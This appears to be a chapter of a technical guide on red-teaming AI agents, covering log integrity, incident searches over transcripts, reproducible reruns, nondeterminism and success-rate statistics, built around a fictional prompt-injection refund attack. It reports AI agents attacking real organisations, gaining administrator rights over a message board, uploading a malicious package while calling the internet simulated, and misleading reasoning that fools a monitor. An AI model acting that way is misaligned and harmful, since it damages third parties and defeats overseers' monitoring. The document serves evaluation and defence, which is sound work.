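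Collecting logs from inside the sandbox is also risky because an agent can put a link to a protected file where the harness expects a log, and a harness with greater permissions may follow the link. UK AISI tightened Inspect's rules for reading files out of Docker sandboxes partly for this reason. Until late October, Inspect could also read some truncated logs as empty, so a reviewer might have mistaken a damaged file for a run in which nothing happened. Inspect now reports an error.

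Language models that review logs are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because the logs they read include the altered delivery guide. A reviewing model should therefore be able only to read the log and return a verdict. The text may still influence that verdict, which matters more as teams search collections too large for any group of people to read.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic had long kept transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations but had read few of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that, except for some high-risk tests, the company generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after testing. Anthropic began searching the transcripts after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

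The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. AI agents did much of the searching. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude was supposed to be attacking invented companies, but a configuration error had left it with internet access. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

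This search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. The searchers had evidently based their list on what they believed about the environments. If they had compared it with an independent count, such as billing records for the same months, they might have noticed the gap sooner.

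Anthropic describes the second, much wider search in an assessment published in September. The company gathered about 481 million transcripts, including all those of its internal red team and many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and subordinate agents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

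Anthropic used two stages because real incidents are so rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that Claude reviewed. If a reviewer wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand, people have to check 9,200 false alarms to find those seven. A reviewer that flags less readily saves them work but is more likely to miss a real case.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence of how many others it might have missed. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still catch all four one time in 16. These four were also an easier test than unknown cases would be, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. The first stage can't detect a run whose transcript shows no address, for instance because a script made the connection and printed nothing. It could miss encoded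 commands for the same reason.

Claude may also misjudge a transcript at the second stage. Anthropic tested its routine offline monitor, a separate system in which a model reads transcripts after the event, on the July incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while repeatedly writing that the internet around it was simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.

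Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In another incident, the monitor would probably have caught an internal research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The tool calls and results alone didn't trigger a flag. A better search would check each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and have people review the cases where the verdicts differ.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation. In July it largely accepted the models' own accounts and wrote that they had believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it considered that claim too strong. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described what it was seeing as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation, and they classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. A log that kept the reasoning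 but shortened the tool outputs would have supported the July interpretation and made the September one very hard to reach.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack on it, doing in hours what would usually take days. The company first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. A team that plans to search red-team logs with a model should check beforehand that the model's safety filters won't block them.

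*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with records from its own servers. It deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted commands.

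Most of the 17,600 actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The failures still show an investigator how the agents found the route that worked. Fortune also quotes an observation that every destructive command to the cloud service included a setting that simulates the action without performing it. A log that recorded command names but not their settings would have made the attack look far more destructive.

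Hugging Face, the victim, couldn't identify the attacker from its own records. On 16 July it still didn't know which model was behind the agents, and the two investigations were connected only after OpenAI asked about the credentials.

Wijk and colleagues investigated from OpenAI's side, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also had a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in OpenAI's software package store, with over 70,000 messages and files. From these records, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

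The records were incomplete in several ways:

- **Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Missing activity.** To measure the gaps, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Container resets had wiped some of the rest, and some transcripts broke off early.
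- **Other channels.** Agents also exchanged information elsewhere, for instance through files on outside services.
- **Possible tampering.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but couldn't exclude it.

The check with 100 random messages is worth copying, since it measures one record against another instead of assuming that either is complete.

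The material was also hard to analyze. The investigators spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose, although they saw no sign of it.

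OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published findings, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and see complete transcripts or environments. METR's later agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

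### Asking which past runs used a faulty configuration

Anthropic could search its own archive, but a smaller company that hires an evaluator usually has none and may never learn that the test environment was faulty. A commentary in SC Media, a computer security publication, proposes giving customers a contractual right to request a search. If an evaluator discovers a serious defect in its test environment, the customer could have it check all of that customer's past runs and report which ones used the faulty configuration.

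The commentary proposes requiring evaluators to notify a customer of any material defect in a configuration, harness or shared service that the customer's runs passed through, even if they found it during someone else's test. Most contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement. The case for broader notice is that customers can share infrastructure. Both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in environments built by the evaluation company Irregular, which later traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in one test scenario.

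To answer such a request, the evaluator needs a dated record of every run with the following fields:

- the version of the environment or harness
- the network policy that was actually in effect
- the list or range of targets
- the configuration of the model and its safeguards
- whether the customer shared the environment with others
- an identifier for the evidence the evaluator has kept

Suppose the evaluator in the refund test finds in June that version 4 of its network policy left a route to the internet open. It searches its records for that version and tells the retailer that runs 0120 to 0137 used it and later runs didn't. The retailer then knows which transcripts to examine for refunds outside the stand-in payment system. If the evaluator's staff changed the policy by hand without recording which runs used it, they have to work out which runs were affected from whatever logs remain.

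The right depends on somebody finding the defect first, and a duty to report defects could discourage an evaluator from looking for them unless the contract also requires regular checks. A match shows only that a run was exposed to the fault. The customer still needs the transcript or network log to learn whether anything happened, so the clause is much less useful if the evaluator has already deleted those records.

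### The duty to document under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires documentation from providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025.

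The duty in Article 55 falls on the model's provider, so the retailer doesn't take it on by building a support assistant on someone else's model. The article also doesn't list the fields of a log, require a hash chain or set a period for keeping transcripts. A provider could arguably meet the wording on adversarial testing with a careful report on methods and results, then delete the transcripts behind it. If someone discovered a fault in the test environment a year later, the provider would have no way to find out what its model had done.

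## Running the same test again

In June, the retailer announces that it has fixed the support assistant, and a tester has to check. The tester could score the March transcripts again, repeat the March test on the new assistant, or ask another team to look for the weakness with its own methods. People call all three "reproducing" a result, but the tester would learn something different from each.

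### Replay, rerun and replication

A replay uses the saved transcripts instead of calling the target again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes an Inspect command that scores an existing log with either the original scorer or a different one, which saves a lot of time and model costs. If the testers decide in June that a written promise of a refund should also count as a success, a replay shows how many March attempts would have counted. It shows nothing about the new assistant, because every answer in the transcripts came from the old one. The new scorer can use only what the harness saved in March. The command also uses the model address recorded in the log, which is another reason to rescore only trusted logs, as the reference page *inspect score* advises.

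A rerun repeats the whole test from the same configuration and gets new answers from the target. If only the assistant has changed since March, a rerun can show whether the fix works. But it also repeats any mistakes in the set-up. If the stand-in payment system wrongly records a refund whenever the assistant asks about one, the rerun will contain the same false refunds.

Inspect's retry command resumes an interrupted run instead of starting the test again. UK AISI explains that it reuses finished attempts where it can. If a run of ten attempts crashed after six, the retry would keep those six and add four more. Inspect matches attempts by identifier, so a team that shuffles its test cases with its own code should give each case a fixed identifier before shuffling. Otherwise, Inspect may match old results to the wrong cases without a warning.

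In an independent replication, another team tests the same claim with its own harness, planted text and scorer. If that team also gets the assistant to pay out, the weakness probably doesn't depend on one planted paragraph or on a bug in one ledger check. A failed replication is harder to interpret. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the original claim may be wrong, the methods may differ, or the provider may have changed the system without changing its name. If nobody can establish which system the first team tested, the second team can't tell which explanation is right.

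### What the tool has to fix

To rerun a test, the tool must be able to reload everything that could affect the result. The configuration file below is for run 0137, the fictional run whose seventh attempt produced the 38-euro refund. The codes after "sha256" are shortened hashes.

```yaml
run: "0137"
target:
  build: support-assistant 5.2
  model: example-model-2026-01-20
  system_prompt: sha256:5b1e...
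  tool_definitions: sha256:c07a...
  hostile_text_filter: "1.4"
sampling:
  temperature: 0.7
  max_tokens: 800
  seed: none
attack:
  altered_guide: sha256:91d3...
  customer_question: sha256:2f66...
  customer_order_seed: 42
  attempts: 10
harness:
  commit: a41f9c2
  package_lockfile: sha256:d8b0...
  sandbox_image: refund-test@sha256:e4f7...
  network_policy: "4"
start_state:
  accounts: sha256:77ac...
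  payment_ledger: sha256:0c19...
  clock: 2026-03-10T10:00:00Z
scorer:
  ledger_check: "3"
```

The file should include the tool definitions, which describe what each tool does, because they are part of the model's input. An assistant may behave differently if the refund tool's description changes from "issues a refund" to "issues a refund that a manager has approved".

The file has two seeds because the harness and the model are randomized separately. The harness's seed, 42, sets which invented customer asks first, so that order can be repeated exactly. The model's seed is "none", so its sampling can vary between runs.

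Hashes identify content more reliably than names do. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of Git, the version control system, where somebody can move a tag such as "release-2" to different code, but a commit hash is calculated from the content. The same applies to container images, the packaged file systems from which sandboxes start. The name "refund-test:latest" may refer to a new image tomorrow, but the digest, a hash of the image, always refers to the same one. Inspect can build a sandbox from a Dockerfile, but rebuilding from the same file later may fetch newer packages. The team should therefore identify the image that ran by its digest. It also has to keep a copy of the image and its packages. When the small package left-pad disappeared from the JavaScript registry npm in 2016, thousands of software builds broke.

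Package versions matter because harness updates can change results. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect lists a fix that stops long responses from Google's Gemini models being cut off at an output cap. If an attack's harmful text came after the cap, a scorer could have marked the attack a failure before the update and a success after it.

The starting state is easy to overlook. In the refund test, the ledger should contain the same eight old refunds at the start of every attempt. If the refund from attempt 7 is still there in attempt 8, the payment system may reject a second refund for the same parcel, and the attack would then fail for a reason unrelated to the model.

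The date can also change the result of a repeated test. A parcel due on 9 March is one day late on 10 March but three months late in June, and the longer delay might make the assistant more generous. The harness can set the sandbox's clock to the original test date, but the component that connects to the model provider should keep the real date, because secure connections can fail when a clock is months behind.

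Testers can't control some settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related sampling settings as removed from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Requests that include them now return an error. For such a model, the file should record that the provider controls the sampling.

### Comparing two configurations

Run 0137 produced four refunds in ten attempts. In June, run 0171 uses the same attack on the repaired assistant and produces none. The tool loads both configuration files, ignores fields that always differ, such as the run number, and lists the rest:

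| Field | Run 0137, March | Run 0171, June |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant build | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Hostile-text filter | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Package lockfile | d8b0... | 4e92... |

The retailer may credit its new filter, but two other changes could also explain the result. The testers can repeat the June run three times, each time with one field back at its March value. If refunds return only with the old filter, the retailer is probably right. If no single change brings them back, two of the changes may each be enough to block the attack, and the team has to try combinations. Three fields with two values each allow eight combinations. The March run, the June run and the three repeats cover five, which leaves three to test. Each combination needs enough attempts to distinguish a real change from luck.

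Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes, but a script can compare dozens of past runs fairly quickly by reading only each log's header, which holds the configuration and overall scores.

Inspect's default for model-based scoring can make comparisons between models misleading. According to the tutorial in UK AISI's *Inspect*, the model under test also grades the answers unless the tester names another model. A team that keeps this default and switches the target to a newer model therefore changes the grader too, even though only one field in the file is different.

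### Why the same settings give different answers

Answers are expected to vary at a temperature of 0.7 with no seed. On most servers, the same input doesn't produce the same text even at temperature 0, although the model should then always choose the most likely next token.

Rounding is part of the reason the same test can give different results. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. A computer that keeps three digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

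Repeating a test can give a different result mainly because the server processes it in a batch with other people's requests. The routines on the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, divide up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. People often blame the GPU's many cores, which can finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines considers this explanation incomplete, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time.

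Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, use a sum of four numbers to illustrate how a model's output can depend on how many requests arrive together. If a request arrives alone, two processors share the work and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each processor handles whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in order. The two methods can round differently, which slightly changes the model's scores for possible next tokens. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output builds on that choice.

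Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In the refund test, a similar near-tie between tokens could decide whether the assistant calls the refund tool.

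Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines' test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. Thinking Machines hadn't put much effort into speed, but measurements in 2026 also showed large slowdowns. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave the serving software SGLang 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. SGLang had to run all 11 through the slower kernels, and its output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

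Both groups developed methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way and then check it in blocks of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need repeatable answers. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size while generating, so the kernels always divide the additions in the same way. Their system handled 15 to 324% more work than batch-invariant kernels. The guarantee covers only the same hardware, software and number format, so a team that keeps the model but replaces its GPUs may get different answers.

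A red team may not want full determinism when it estimates how often an attack works. A thousand identical answers amount to one observation. Customers will use a server where batches vary, so the estimate should include that variation. Determinism is more useful for finding causes, because an engineer can delete one sentence from the planted paragraph and know that any change in the answer came from the deletion.

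### Models that change or disappear

Red teams usually can't choose the kernels for a hosted model, and they may not notice when the provider changes the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

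OpenAI's older programming interface returns a code called `system_fingerprint`, which is supposed to identify the configuration that served a request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt, seed and account and a temperature of 0. They found between 37 and 223 different codes per name. Even for the name with the fewest, a dated version from May 2024, the most common code accounted for only 18.8% of responses. A tester therefore can't use the code to confirm that two runs had the same target. The variation doesn't prove that the models behaved differently, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, and a change of server software might be enough to alter it.

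Testers can also look for model changes without access to the provider's systems. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on hourly checks of 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months. The method requests a single token and tracks the probabilities the model assigned, so it works only if the provider reveals them. It costs about $0.14 a year. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Providers confirmed none of the details. Two replied that they couldn't share any, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

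*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case, where the user has no special access. It treats detecting a change as a statistical test, so a stricter threshold for raising an alarm means fewer false alarms but more missed changes.

Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss a stronger solution, in which the provider runs the model in protected hardware that signs a statement of the exact configuration with each answer. Testers could then confirm whether a rerun used the same configuration, provided the operator had set up the hardware honestly. However, providers would have to build this system, and the infrastructure for it doesn't exist at commercial scale.

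A test can't be rerun once the model has been withdrawn. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to the model began to fail on 30 November. The company acknowledges that researchers can no longer use retired models in comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that keeping old models public is costly and complex.

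OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It scheduled the dated version of GPT-5 from August 2025 to shut down on 11 December 2026. It also scheduled its hosted evaluation product and its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A team that kept its system prompt only on OpenAI's servers had to copy it before then to rerun its tests.

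Attacker models also change and disappear, though an open-weight model is easier to preserve than a hosted one. If a language model writes the planted paragraph, rerunning the model will probably produce a different paragraph, and a lower success rate might only mean that the new attacks are weaker. The tool should save every generated attack so that testers can send the old texts to the new target. This works well for the refund test, where the attack is one paragraph. In a longer conversation, the attacker's third message may respond to something the new target never produced. Saved attacks allow a comparison with the earlier run, and a fresh attacker tests whether the fix holds against someone who adapts, so it makes sense to run both.

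### The harness is part of the result

In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

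| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores came from different effort levels, but the gap remains when the effort is the same. At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 percentage points, compared with 27 from going from no reasoning to maximum effort in the Standard harness.

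OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support the basic point.

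ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The scores are easy to misuse when the harness isn't named. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had also made this comparison.

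ARC-AGI-3 tests puzzle-solving, so the size of the gap may not carry over to red-teaming, but a harness can also change whether an attack works. If the harness drops old messages, the altered delivery guide may be gone by the time a customer asks about a refund. If it summarises them, the summary may keep the false refund policy but leave out that it came from a document. The refund test should handle long conversations exactly as the retailer's live assistant does. Otherwise the testers could report that an attack fails when it would work on real customers.

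### When an exact repeat is impossible

For most hosted targets, a tool could at least show how far to trust a rerun by marking each configuration field as fixed, recorded or unknown. In the refund test, the altered guide and the sandbox image are fixed. The model version is recorded, because the provider reports it but could change the model without changing the reported version. The batch size on the provider's servers is unknown. If the June result differs and every fixed field matches, the tester knows to look next at the recorded and unknown fields.

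The harness can also send a small set of harmless control questions before every run and compare the answers with earlier ones. A clear shift suggests the provider has changed something, but unchanged answers don't rule out a change in how the model handles attacks.

The best time to prepare for a model's withdrawal is while the old model and its replacement are both available. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both and compare the outputs. A red team can do the same with the requests that expose each unfixed weakness. OpenAI's interface can return a model's shutdown date, so the harness could check it at the start of each run and warn testers in time to make the comparison.

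Teams could also save a complete snapshot of the test environment, but the storage required depends heavily on the method. Suppose the sandbox takes up 8 gigabytes and a campaign has 3,000 attempts. Saving a full copy for each attempt takes 24 terabytes. If each attempt changes 50 megabytes, saving one shared starting copy and the changes from each attempt takes about 158 gigabytes. The team can reduce this further by keeping the changes only for attempts that succeeded or ended in an error.

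Models are more expensive to keep. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 235-billion-parameter model take up 470 gigabytes, and running it requires suitable GPUs. Nobody outside the provider can save a copy of a hosted model, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down.

Snapshots also preserve credentials, personal data and software with known vulnerabilities, so an old one needs the same protection as the logs and should run only on an isolated network. For the refund test, it seems reasonable to keep the full snapshot until a retest confirms the fix. After that, the configuration file, attack texts and transcripts are enough to replay the test or for another team to replicate it, and they take up little space.

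## Measuring how often an attack works

Run 0137 got four refunds from the support assistant in ten attempts. If the testers had planned 20 attempts from the start, and the other ten had produced two refunds with the same configuration, the success rate would have been 40% in the first batch and 20% in the second, because the assistant's output varies between attempts. One refund is enough to prove that the weakness exists, but to judge how often it will cost the retailer money, the team needs a success rate and some idea of how much chance could have affected it.

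### The rate and its interval

Six refunds in 20 attempts make a rate of 30%. A confidence interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with that result. The Wilson interval suits small tests, and *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, defines its ends as the two values of p that solve

(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p) / N

Here p̂ is the observed rate, N is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the refund test, the equation becomes (0.30 − p)² = 0.192 p(1 − p). Its solutions are 0.146 and 0.519, so the attack may work between about 15% and 52% of the time. With 60 refunds in 200 attempts, the interval would run from 24% to 37%, so ten times as many attempts would make it about a third as wide.

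Many people learn a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus a margin. The margin is zero when a test has no successes, which would make 20 failed attempts look like proof that the attack never works.

A tool could print the result like this:

| Item | Refund test |
|---|---|
| Successes | 6 |
| Attempts | 20, none left out because of errors |
| One attempt | One question from an invented customer, with the ledger reset |
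| Stopping rule | 20 attempts, fixed in advance |
| Scorer | Ledger check, version 3 |
| Rate and 95% interval | 30%, from 15% to 52% |

People tend to leave the stopping rule out of their reports, although it can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose a tester stops at the first success and divides one by the number of attempts. If the attack works 30% of the time, the reported rate will average 52%, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%.

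The tool also has to report how it combined results from different attacks. If one planted paragraph works in nine of ten attempts and another in none of 90, the pooled rate is 9%, but the average of the two paragraphs' rates is 45%. *Cortex* reports both kinds of figure separately. Both are correct, but a retailer that sees only the 9% could miss that one paragraph almost always works.

### Several tries at the same target

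An attacker who has altered the delivery guide gets another try whenever a customer asks about a late parcel. If attempts are independent and each works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.30, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The uncertainty in p carries over to this figure, which is 79% at the low end of the interval for p and more than 99.9% at the high end.

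*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. This rule is useful for measuring how dependable an attack is. Under it, the refund attack's chance of success over ten attempts is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If a report gives only a "success rate over ten attempts", readers can't tell which rule it used.

The formula fails if p differs between cases. Suppose the planted paragraph works 60% of the time for half of the customers and never for the others, perhaps because their parcels arrived on time. The average is still 30%. But if someone makes ten tries with one randomly chosen customer, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 50%, because the attack never works for half of the customers.

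In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how an attack's probability of success varies across requests, instead of using one average. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of about two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small changes to the text of a request was at first less successful than a more sophisticated one but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

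Attempts also aren't independent if a fixed seed or a cached answer makes them copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports such a case in a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Every stored response came from the model, so reading them couldn't reveal the fault. A tool should at least warn when all attempts share the same input and seed.

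### Retesting after a fix

The June retest, run 0171, produced no refunds in ten attempts. If the repaired assistant still paid out with probability p, the chance of seeing no refund in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
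| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten failed attempts can't rule out an attack that still works a quarter of the time. Suppose the June plan also includes 20 attempts, and none produces a refund. If the repair had made no difference, the six refunds would have been equally likely to fall on any of the 40 attempts from March and June, and the chance of all six falling in March would be about 1%. So the repair probably helped, but the attack might still work up to 14% of the time.

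Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a refund, or 473 if the team wants to allow for one. A good repair can also fail this test by bad luck. An assistant that still gives a refund once in 200 attempts, a rate of 0.5%, gets through 299 attempts without one only 22% of the time.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the attack could occur and how much harm it would do. If 5,000 customers ask about late parcels each month, a 1% rate means about 50 refunds, or 1,900 euros at 38 euros each. For a tool that can delete the customer database, 1% would be far too high. The finding's entry in the company's vulnerability queue should include the number of attempts and the bound, so that nobody later takes "fixed" to mean that the attack can't succeed.

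The bound applies only to the attack that the testers repeated. After 299 failures with the March paragraph, they still know little about how often a different one would work, such as one that says a manager has already approved the refund. A real attacker who sees the old text fail will write another. The team could generate and test 299 different paragraphs, but the bound would then apply to their generator's average success rate, and an attacker can use whichever paragraph works best.

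When an attacker adapts, the steps of an attack depend on each other, so *Cortex* treats the whole attack, with its own fixed budget, as a single trial. If each attack may send 50 messages, 299 trials could take 14,950 messages. The resulting bound would apply to attackers with the same skill and budget. Few teams will pay human testers to do that much, so it seems more honest to report what the adaptive testers tried, for how long and with what result, and to make the 1% claim only for the attacks that the software repeated.

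### When the scorer is wrong

The ledger check makes few mistakes because a refund either appears in the ledger or doesn't. If the testers also want to know how often the assistant promises a refund, they will probably use a language model to score the replies, and it will misclassify some of them.

Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it counts, and specificity is the share of real failures that it correctly leaves out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

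true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. About 59 of 1,000 replies would contain a real promise. The scorer correctly flags 53 of them and wrongly flags 47 of the other 941, for a total of 100. Almost half of the reported successes are false, although the scorer classifies about 95% of replies correctly.

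The same scorer's errors have little effect on a high success rate. Correcting for them changes an observed 30% to 29%, and when the true rate is above one in three, the scorer undercounts successes. Scorer error therefore distorts the measured rate most after a repair, when nearly all attempts fail and the scorer may count any of those failures as a success.

A team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of replies, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people labelled 100 real promises and 100 harmless replies, and the model classified 90 of the promises and 95 of the harmless replies correctly. Even with 1,000 attempts and an observed rate of 10%, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from 0% to about 10%. Most of that width comes from the small sample of harmless replies. If people labelled 1,000 of those and the error rate stayed the same, the interval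 would shrink to about 3% to 9%. Lee and colleagues therefore start with a small pilot sample and use it to decide which kind of reply needs more labels.

The correction is less reliable when its denominator is small. For example, if a scorer has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of unstable results and much wider intervals in such cases.

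The formula can also give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied it to AI-written reviews of scientific papers, set such results to zero. For a red team, a zero of this kind means that any successes are indistinguishable from the scorer's false alarms, so the attack may still have worked.

The correction also cannot recover successes when the scorer reports none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model checked the conversations of agents that handled customer transactions. In one batch it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. Overall, it found about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. A red team should therefore have people read a random sample of the attempts that its scorer marked as failures, even when the reported rate is zero.

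### How well model-based scorers agree with people

In 2026 measurements, some scoring models agreed closely with human reviewers and others did much worse. In *RedDarwin* (2026), two people checked 100 responses to jailbreak attacks and counted 42 and 45 successes. The scoring model counted 47 and agreed with each person on at least 95% of the responses. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 279 conversations, which three models then scored. F1, which falls when a scorer misses violations or reports false ones, was 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen-3-8B.

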